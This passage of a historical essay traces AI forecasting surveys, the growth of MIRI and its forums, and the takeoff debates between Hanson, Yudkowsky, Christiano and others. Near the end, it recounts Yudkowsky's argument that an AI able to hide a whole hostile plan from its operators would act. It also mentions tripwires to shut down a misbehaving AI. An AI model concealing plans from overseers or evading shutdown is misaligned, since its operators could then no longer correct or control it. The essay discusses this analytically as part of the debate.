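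In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, concluded from the surveys and audits that nobody could reasonably be confident either that AI would arrive within thirty years or that it would take more than a hundred.

Muehlhauser reviewed several forecasting methods and found a weakness in each. Experts had a poor record. Hardware trends were fairly reliable for a decade or so but did not show when the software would be ready. Many events could also break a trend. For example, a war or the end of Moore's law could slow progress, while a sudden discovery or a rush of investment could speed it up. He thought people could still improve their forecasts by stating probabilities, combining many opinions and watching for signs that should change their minds.

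*Futurism's Track Record*, an essay from around the same time, called for a doctoral thesis on how well futurists had done, which suggests the question had been little studied. It also proposed judging roughly whether an untested technology is possible at all by watching how informed opinion changes as evidence builds up. In 1955, few leading thinkers apart from Turing, von Neumann, Good and some others thought general AI would be feasible. By 1980, after progress in computing and neuroscience, many more did, which is a reason to expect AI eventually but doesn't show when it would arrive.

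Muehlhauser's advice remains a good warning against confidence. A person who followed it in 2013 would have given substantial weight to both the 2020s and the twenty-second century, and could not have been badly surprised by either. But such a wide interval hardly helps anyone decide how urgently to prepare. Muehlhauser accepted this and argued that people should prepare for both early and late dates.

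### The surveys since 2016

Katja Grace and colleagues ran much larger surveys. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, which avoided asking only enthusiasts. They got 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent. They repeated the survey in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a later round, extended to six conferences and journals, which received 2,778 replies in late 2023.

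Their definition of high-level machine intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since unaided machines must be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The estimated date by which there was an even chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the estimate moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

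The change is probably real, since the questions were nearly the same and Grace and colleagues found that adding more conferences made little difference. But the dates themselves are much less certain than the change. When they asked about occupations instead of tasks, the even-odds date for machines that could do all of them was 2116, nearly seventy years later, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The median wait was 17 years when people were asked to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years when they were asked for the probability at a given year. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave dates about eleven years earlier than the others. A different mix of questions or countries could therefore have moved the headline date by as much as ChatGPT did.

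The short-term forecasts are easier to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from one of these surveys, but warned that judging when AI first achieved something is hard and subjective. Experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay in 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. In 2023, the jobs respondents most often listed among the last that machines would take over were computer and mathematical ones, but these are among the fields in which AI has since advanced fastest.

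Opinions about takeoff hardly changed over the same period, even though language models had convinced many researchers that human-level AI was closer. Grace's team asked researchers to judge an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, about half of respondents gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

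### Forecasters with a record

Another approach is to ask people who have forecast other things well. Tetlock's later research identified "superforecasters", amateurs who had done unusually well in tournaments on world events. He and others founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts. One question was when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median superforecaster gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and 20.5 percent by 2050. Superforecasters had earned their record on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody had tested them over decades.

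In April and May 2026, the institute asked a new panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that it happens this century. That assumption makes the dates earlier, as it did in Alexander's surveys, because it excludes the possibility that AI takes longer. Even so, the dates are far later than the forecasts of models based on computing trends, which now centre on the 2030s.

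Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions, and that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to test whose judgement is better. The nearest substitute is scoring predictions of smaller steps. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 percent, which was closer but still much too low.

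## How the discussions became a community with institutions

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people working on general AI expected a faster takeoff than other researchers did. Among the debaters, views on takeoff also differed between groups. From 1999, those most convinced of a hard takeoff gathered in more selective forums, started an institute and found donors for it. Their critics kept arguing with them, but few worked at the institute.

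| Venue | What it made possible | View of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians list, 1991 or 1992 | Open argument about any future technology | No common view |
| Singularitarian list, 1999 | Finding people with money or skills | Mostly off-topic |
| SL4, 2000 | Advanced discussion without repeating the basics | Mostly hard, with vocal dissenters |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Paid work on safe AI | Hard |
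| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | University posts and academic papers | Mixed |
| Singularity Summits, 2006 | Contact with scientists, donors and the public | Mixed |
| Overcoming Bias, 2006 | A long public debate between two opponents | Split between Hanson and Yudkowsky |
| LessWrong, 2009 | A steady supply of recruits | Mostly hard |

### From arguing to recruiting

Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that the Extropians list, at its best, was a group of very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". Its members liked spectacular technology, clever reasoning and heated arguments about politics in the remote future. These habits helped them find objections, as in the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, but rarely led to projects.

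Yudkowsky designed the Singularitarian list to produce projects. He vetted every applicant himself, partly by asking what they planned to post first. Members could announce projects, propose businesses and ask for help. If someone posted an opinion, another member could respond and the original poster could answer once, but then they had to continue elsewhere. Anyone who wanted to discuss whether the singularity was desirable had to go back to the Extropians. The list had many intelligent members but little money, so Yudkowsky was willing to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

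He announced the list on 5 April 1999 and planned to open it on 11 April. Its charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", and some later histories repeat the month, but 11 March was a Thursday that year and 11 April was a Sunday.

The rules kept the list practical, but they also excluded the kind of argument that More and Hanson had used against a hard takeoff, so a member who thought the plan rested on a mistake had no good place on the list to explain why.

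### The Institute and its donors

Fifteen months later Yudkowsky had wealthy backers, and on 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The Institute's official purpose, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It launched the Flare programming language in 2001 and cancelled it two years later. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality.

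Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. In December 2005 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, and the Institute raised the full amount by February 2006.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011. They told Karnofsky (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of this, between a third and a half of the total.

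Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also became a donor. The staff said he had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and found none. Hanson's objections had been public for years, so Tallinn had either missed them or found them unconvincing. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, he asked for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally.

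### Hibbard's case for regulation

In May 2003, SL4 members argued about whether governments should regulate AI. Ben Goertzel said the answer depended largely on how AI took off. If one radical insight set off a hard takeoff, regulators would have no time to act, but if AI arrived gradually, regulation and peer review could help. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring.

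Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, expected a soft takeoff. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard 2003), he guessed that the first intelligent machines might be decades away. He expected the singularity, by which he meant a very rapid rise in intelligence to very high levels, to follow years or decades later. He thought engineers would still have difficult problems to solve, and even a superintelligent machine would need a lot of experience to learn good judgement.

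He saw three possible policies:

- **Ban AI.** The computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested this in *Wired* in 2000. Hibbard thought that people would want the benefits too much and that nobody could stop outlaw projects.
- **Leave AI unregulated.** Hibbard said the Institute and most SL4 members preferred this. He put the probability that it would lead to unsafe AI close to 1.
- **Regulate AI.** Designers would have to convince inspectors that their systems were safe.

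The most serious objection was that regulation would slow down careful projects and let a careless one win. Hibbard answered that an outlaw project would have to hide its computers and staff, while a government could fund a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His answer on countries that refused to regulate was weaker. He called them "a disturbing problem" and hoped the world would be more cooperative by then.

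Hibbard expected little political demand for regulation until machines began to surprise the public with their intelligence. This was a good forecast, since European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to their draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. His technical proposal was less convincing. He wanted to reward an AI for making people happy, with the AI judging their happiness from their faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky later objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

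### Oxford and the Summits

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg joined him there. People from the mailing lists could now earn a salary studying these questions at a university. Bostrom thought the institute worked well alongside the Singularity Institute, because Oxford could more easily hire young academics and reach policy-makers, while the Singularity Institute could hire people with unusual backgrounds. The Oxford institute had no official view of takeoff. Bostrom leaned towards a fast one, but Hanson, a research associate there, disagreed.

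The Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and repeated it every year until 2012, usually in the Bay Area or New York. The Summits made a small profit and introduced the subject to people who would never have joined SL4. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Institute, named Chalmers as one of the people the Summits had brought in.

Summit speakers did not always agree with the Institute. After watching Kurzweil and Thiel speak at the Summit, Karnofsky concluded that both disagreed with the Institute about safety. Kurzweil seemed to rely on transparency and strong institutions, and Thiel wanted faster innovation in general.

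### Who joined, and what they believed

The book on rationality that Yudkowsky had planned in 2003 probably grew into his posts on Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong. In its review of 2009, the Institute called LessWrong "a key venue" for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the Institute there. In February 2010 Yudkowsky began a long Harry Potter story about a scientifically minded Harry. Several of the Institute's larger donors discovered the Institute through the story.

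Some LessWrong members noticed that this way of recruiting affected opinion about takeoff. In a discussion from about 2010, one wrote that every full-time employee and volunteer of the Institute they knew of thought a hard takeoff much more likely than Hanson did. At a workshop after the previous year's Summit, every participant had wanted brain emulation to arrive before other forms of AI, apparently because they feared a hard takeoff. But the member admitted that people from the Institute had probably chosen the participants. Another member added that people who find a hard takeoff plausible are more likely to want to work at the Institute, and that once there they hear more arguments for it than against it.

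The staff's agreement was therefore weak evidence that they were right. Some people at the Institute did disagree. While living at its house as a visiting fellow, Katja Grace argued on her blog that a hard takeoff was very unlikely.

Doubting a hard takeoff didn't always make people less worried. Another LessWrong member listed reasons to ignore the danger, then estimated a 30 percent chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen takeoffs would be hard, a 10 percent chance that it would lack adequate safeguards, and a 10 percent chance that it would then go wrong. Multiplied together, these give a 0.3 percent chance of disaster, which the member called "completely unacceptable". All three inputs were guesses, but someone who reasoned this way could reject the Institute's forecast and still support its work.

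### The profession's answer

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Margaret Boden, but none of the main participants in the forum debates. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

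Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The subgroup that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to nearer problems. But the panel also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. The panel's other subgroups discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability.

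The report gave little argument for its scepticism. It described AI as a field of fairly steady progress whose researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. This is a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late, but it doesn't show that the takeoff afterwards would be slow. A LessWrong member complained that they could find nothing from the panel that justified its position.

Within about five years, the mood had changed. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the panel with Horvitz, told an audience in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that many AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. Selman thought the success of neural networks supported Moravec's view that AI had been waiting for better hardware, and noted that researchers had not predicted that success.

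*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-term Stanford project of the same name back to the panel. Although the sceptics had rejected the debaters' conclusions, they had given other researchers a respectable place to discuss the debaters' questions.

### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky took AI risk seriously before he criticised the Institute. In a June 2010 post on the blog of GiveWell (2010), he called it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012 he explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, where many of its supporters would read it. He made three main objections:

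- **Safety by theory alone.** Suppose the Institute built a superintelligence and a hundred experts checked the argument that its goals were safe. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
- **Tools and agents.** Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought general AI could also work as a "tool" that gives advice, which would be much safer than an "agent" that acts. He had found no clear explanation from the Institute of why it would have to be an agent.
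- **The jump.** The Institute's work seemed to depend on a "discrete jump" from specialised programs to a vastly superhuman machine. Karnofsky thought specialised programs might first change the world, or improve people's ability to prepare, so much that any earlier theory of safety would be useless.

He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and he thought it was too inclined to hire and listen to people who shared its assumptions. Its staff seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. In 2009 two former employees had stolen $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

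Muehlhauser had gone from intern to executive director in seven months the year before. He agreed with much of the criticism of the Institute's past management. He wrote that when he first phoned its advisers, most said nobody from the Institute had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended the research. Muehlhauser accepted that building a safe superintelligence was very hard but argued that people would almost certainly get an unsafe one if nobody tried. Yudkowsky thought that designing a safe tool would be nearly as hard as designing a safe agent and would require the same kind of expertise. One reader added that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding what it would do. A system administrator described how tools become agents in ordinary work. Whenever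 one of his programs reliably gave the right answer, he let it act on the answer to save time.

Developers have since done what the administrator described. The first popular language models mainly answered questions, and companies later let them run programs and carry out long tasks. Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come first, but the distinction gave less protection than he hoped. His third objection has held up better so far. AI has improved over many years rather than in a single jump, and researchers can test safety methods on systems that didn't exist in 2012.

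### A new name

The Institute was already changing when Karnofsky wrote. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) counted more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all earlier years combined, though the 2012 count included some papers whose publication had slipped to 2013. In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a kind of business school for future technology that Kurzweil had co-founded. MIRI (2013) explained that, as part of the sale, it agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013.

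The new name also dropped the word "singularity", which people used for too many different things. In February MIRI described a recent shift away from "movement-building", and in April it announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of safe AI. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of Karnofsky's work at GiveWell, eventually funded MIRI. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that it had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, nearly thirty times what the Institute spent in a year around the time of Karnofsky's interview.

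### A religion, an ideology or a research network?

Some critics think the community's beliefs resemble a religion. During Hanson's 1998 debate, the novelist David Brin and More both saw a religious pattern in talk of the singularity. The novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds". In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian visions of a new world in which people receive perfect bodies.

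Kurzweil provides the best evidence for this reading. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he called the singularity our "destiny" and, when asked in a documentary whether God exists, replied, "Not yet". Kurzweil answers that his forecasts come from data on computing. The resemblance to religion could explain why some people found the idea attractive, but it can't show whether the forecasts are wrong. The reading is also hard to test, because a religious apocalypse can include both paradise and destruction, so hopes like Kurzweil's and fears like Yudkowsky's both fit.

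Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, are more interested in the belief that advanced AI is inevitable. They trace it to Vinge and Kurzweil, and distinguish it from Bostrom's more cautious claim that superintelligence is likely. They argue that the belief in inevitability may still have influenced Bostrom's forecasts, because about 68 percent of the respondents to his survey with Müller came from conferences the two had helped run. The criticism is fair, although the two groups from outside those conferences gave dates only about a decade later than the survey's headline date.

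They also warn that the belief can help make itself true, because people who are sure somebody will build a powerful AI want to build it first. Yudkowsky's early plans are an example. But Fisher and Severini find untested assumptions among the sceptics too. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, expects growth to level off. In 2005 he fitted a curve of this kind to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72 percent, but internet use in the United States is now about 92 percent.

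In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism into one "TESCREAL bundle", which they connected with eugenics and authoritarian politics. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading intelligence through space, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) describes longtermism as libertarian, Extropian transhumanism plus expansion into space, built on utilitarian ethics. Torres once worked inside the movement, as a research assistant on Kurzweil's later book about the singularity.

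The history of the forums supports part of this account. The same people moved from the Extropians list to SL4, Oxford and LessWrong, and a few rich donors paid for much of the work. But people with this shared background have reached opposite political conclusions. Thiel, once the Institute's largest donor, said in a September 2025 talk that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. Their shared background also doesn't show whether a takeoff would be hard or soft.

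The other reading is that these people formed an open research network that raised important questions early. They were discussing the consequences of superhuman AI more than a decade before many AI researchers took the subject seriously. Their discussions were publicly archived, MIRI published a book in which half the material was Hanson's case against MIRI's own view of takeoff, and LessWrong members praised Karnofsky for his critique. But Yudkowsky kept his AI-box conversations secret, and MIRI's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that publishing general insights about building AI could be dangerous.

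This reading explains more of what the participants wrote, since they often supplied the best objections to one another's arguments. The social explanations better account for why a hard takeoff seemed much more certain inside the Institute than outside it. Anyone could join the debate, but people who were already convinced were more likely to apply for jobs there.

### The Extropians meet again

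More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online on 9 January 2026 with Natasha Vita-More, an artist who had also been prominent on the old Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, describes the discussion. More argued that ageing is killing everybody and that AI could help to stop it, so not using AI would be dangerous too. Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Other participants preferred many layers of imperfect safeguards.

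Vita-More said that they had known one another for decades and were still "not aligned". In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence within about ten years, but by 2026 he wanted everyone to stop trying to build one. More had argued shortly before 1999 that the effects of superintelligence would arrive slowly, and by 2026 he was worried about the harm that delay would do.

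## How the arguments reached later AI researchers

By 2026 people who built and forecast AI were using words that the mailing lists had used twenty years earlier, such as "takeoff" and "recursive self-improvement". This does not prove that the lists persuaded them. The evidence comes in four grades, strongest first:

- **Testimony:** a researcher says who or what changed their mind. This is direct, but people often remember their reasons as tidier than they were.
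- **Citation:** a writer names an earlier work. The writer knew the work, but may have cited it only to disagree.
- **Membership:** a person belonged to a group, worked for it or took its members' money. They probably heard its arguments, and may have rejected them.
- **Similarity:** two people had the same idea, which they may have thought of separately.

Similarity between two arguments is weak evidence that the later one came from the earlier one. For example, several economists have treated more efficient software as extra researchers in recent growth models. Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had already treated faster computers in much the same way, but he calls their work little known. The economists also had their own growth theory to start from, so they probably reinvented the idea.

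### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg is the best documented case. In October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed his views around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from it the claims that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use both would become increasingly valuable, so people would find them. It would then become possible, during the 2020s, to train a program on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. His account is evidence of the influence of a popular book, not of a forum.

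Legg also published his reasoning at the time. He had been predicting human-level AI for 2025 for about ten years when Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, tried to be more precise. His argument was roughly this:

1. The fastest computers would do about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, so computing power would no longer be the obstacle.
2. Neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, which gave designers a working example to follow.
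3. The cortex was much harder to understand. But within ten years, deep belief networks (an early type of deep neural network) or similar methods would probably be powerful enough to take its place.

He thought 2025 was the most likely year. His average estimate was 2028 because he also gave some weight to the 2030s. He put 90 percent of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

Carl Shulman asked in the comments how Legg could be so confident when other people with similar knowledge, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and general AI, and that those he had asked gave dates similar to his. He admitted that this was probably a biased sample. When Kruel interviewed him in 2011, Legg gave a much wider range, with a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050.

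Legg's argument has held up fairly well. A supercomputer reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, two years late, and machine learning advanced without a theory of the cortex, though through transformers rather than the methods he had named. In December 2011 he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures and control a robot arm, came close to this in 2022.

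Legg's 2009 post doesn't mention the growth of data, although he later described it as half of his reasoning. He may simply have left it out, but the discrepancy is a reason to check a recollection from twenty years afterwards against what the person wrote earlier.

### Legg and the Singularity Institute

Legg was part of the Institute's community. Its Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his research, and he spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. He also spoke to British transhumanists. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg gave to fifty people in London on 31 October 2009. The last slide was headed "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario".

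He disagreed with the Institute about what to do. In 2009 he wrote that it seemed to want one centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design, and that relying on a single project would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and concentrate on safety once one of them got close.

Legg was also less sure of a hard takeoff than the Institute was. He told Kruel that the people who understood the first human-level AI would probably scale it up to well above human level, and that the machine was likely to improve itself only after that. Self-improvement could then be very fast, or it could be impossible because extra computing power added too little intelligence. He shared the Institute's fear of AI, which he considered the greatest risk of the century, but he did not accept its plan.

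### The first money for DeepMind

Contacts from the forums also helped Legg and his co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, fund their company, DeepMind. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, interviewed more than 80 people for *The New York Times* and reported that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess, which Hassabis had played as a boy, ranking second in the world in his age group. Thiel and his firm were the first major investors, with £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Blockworks reports that they made the deal in December 2010 and received nearly half of the company.

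Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, but later than people sometimes say. He corrected a forum post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

This is again evidence of membership. The community supplied an introduction and money when few investors cared about general AI, but that doesn't show what the founders believed. It is also unclear how much difference the money made to AI as a whole. Legg told Patel that DeepMind may have sped progress up a bit, but that much of it would have happened before long anyway. He also recalled that it was hard to hire anyone to work on safety. The first person DeepMind hired for this, in about 2013, would do it only part-time because he feared for his career.

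In 2023, Legg still gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028. He later divided the goal in two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, which is close to what he had meant by AGI in 2023, and he gave it the same 50 percent chance by 2028. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

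### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book cited the forums' arguments and brought them to a much larger audience. Its first chapter uses Hanson's growth modes. Later chapters discuss Yudkowsky's seed AI and his proposal that a superintelligence should aim at what people would want if they knew more, as well as Hanson's economy of emulated workers. Bostrom put the argument about takeoff into a simple formula. He avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an almost religious tone.

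In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Neuron Makers recounts. Bill Gates recommended it in 2015. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject, and at the end of that year he co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others.

Musk's recommendation is weaker evidence of the book's influence than a statement that it changed his mind, and he was already worried about AI. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch in about 2012 at which he told Hassabis, who was building AI at DeepMind, that people could escape the Earth's dangers by colonising Mars. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. The book probably strengthened a fear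 he had first got from Hassabis.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, including Altman, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's founding as a disaster, so his influence on that decision had nearly the opposite effect to the one he wanted.

Karnofsky's account is more reliable because he wrote it down at the time. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he said that everything he knew about the issue came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president. Open Philanthropy, which he went on to lead, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. He learned about the question from the forums but then rejected many of the Institute's answers.

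Many working AI researchers found the book's reception maddening. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5 percent said ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 percent said more than twenty-five years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni took this as evidence that experts did not see a threat. But "more than twenty-five years" meant after 2041, which hardly contradicts Bostrom, since respondents to his own survey had put even human-level AI at 2040.

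### Katja Grace and AI Impacts

Grace was a member of the forums who, unusually, had ties to both sides of the 2008 dispute. She wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Hanson, stayed at the Institute's house while arguing against a hard takeoff, and later measured algorithmic progress for MIRI. In 2014 she and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts to look for evidence on the questions debated on the forums.

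Some of AI Impacts' work made the community's own evidence look weaker. Its *AGI-09 Survey* notes that some respondents had asked what "Turing test" meant, and that the surveyors encouraged them to think of a one-hour test because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by trickery. Respondents may therefore have been predicting when different achievements would happen.

AI Impacts also tested whether technologies sometimes jump far ahead of their earlier trend, a claim on which the takeoff debate depended. It examined 38 trends and found ten clear cases of large jumps. One was the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired a shell about six times as high as anything people had sent up before but achieved little militarily. AI Impacts had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its results do not show how common jumps are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this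 and estimated that about 24 percent of technologies have had such a jump. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5 percent.

### Takeoff measured by economic growth

Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, took over from Hanson as the main defender of a gradual takeoff. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* gave the debate a new definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

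World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so doubling takes about 25 years. A four-year doubling needs average growth of 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 percent. Christiano was therefore claiming that the economy would spend four years growing about six times as fast as it does now before it first doubled in a single year. But a slow takeoff in this sense could be over within ten years, whereas Hanson's "soft take-off" of 1998 would last about a century.

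The definition also leaves out whether one project would pull ahead of the rest, which was half of what Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. If a new industry doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's forecast, while everything else grew by 3 percent a year, it would go from 1 percent of the economy to half of it in about thirteen weeks. There would be no four-year doubling beforehand, so this would be a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even if thousands of firms shared evenly in the growth.

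Christiano's main argument was that before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. If the slightly worse AI is almost as useful, it will already be changing the world. He thought "slow" was a misleading word for his view, since a slow takeoff means AI has large effects sooner. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

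### The dialogues of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued in a chat room and published the result (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky did not object to Christiano's definition, as long as turning the solar system into something else within a few days counted as doubling world output. But he was sure that no four-year doubling would come first. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

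He accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor would have nearly as much effect. He gave several reasons:

- **Missing pieces.** A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95 percent of the ability. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used almost all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.
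- **Concealment.** An AI that can hide 95 percent of a hostile plan from its operators will do nothing, because they would catch it. One that can hide the whole plan will act.
- **Regulation.** Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and people then wait for months of testing and approval. A better AI could cut the day to an hour without changing much, until one comes along that can get around the bureaucracy.
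- **Self-improvement.** An AI that helps a little with research may soon lead to one that can redesign itself.

The argument about regulation is the easiest to accept, but regulation affects only whether the AI's abilities show up in economic statistics, not the abilities themselves. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt Christiano's economic measure more than his account of technical progress. The argument about concealment is harder to test, because weak AI would look much like AI that is hiding its strength.

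Christiano replied that large jumps happen mainly where few people are trying, and that AlphaGo had leapt ahead of earlier Go programs because hardly anyone had invested in Go. If companies put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI, he argued, somebody would make the intermediate improvements. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would invest that much, because he thought regulators would keep the most profitable products off the market. Christiano was right on this point. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI and release improved models every few months.

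Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about how to measure a jump. The usual score for how well a language model predicts text had improved smoothly for years, but new abilities appeared at points that nobody had predicted from it. Scott Alexander illustrated the problem with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. It earns a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Christiano offered to predict income, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose, and was sceptical of a theory with no measure to test it on.

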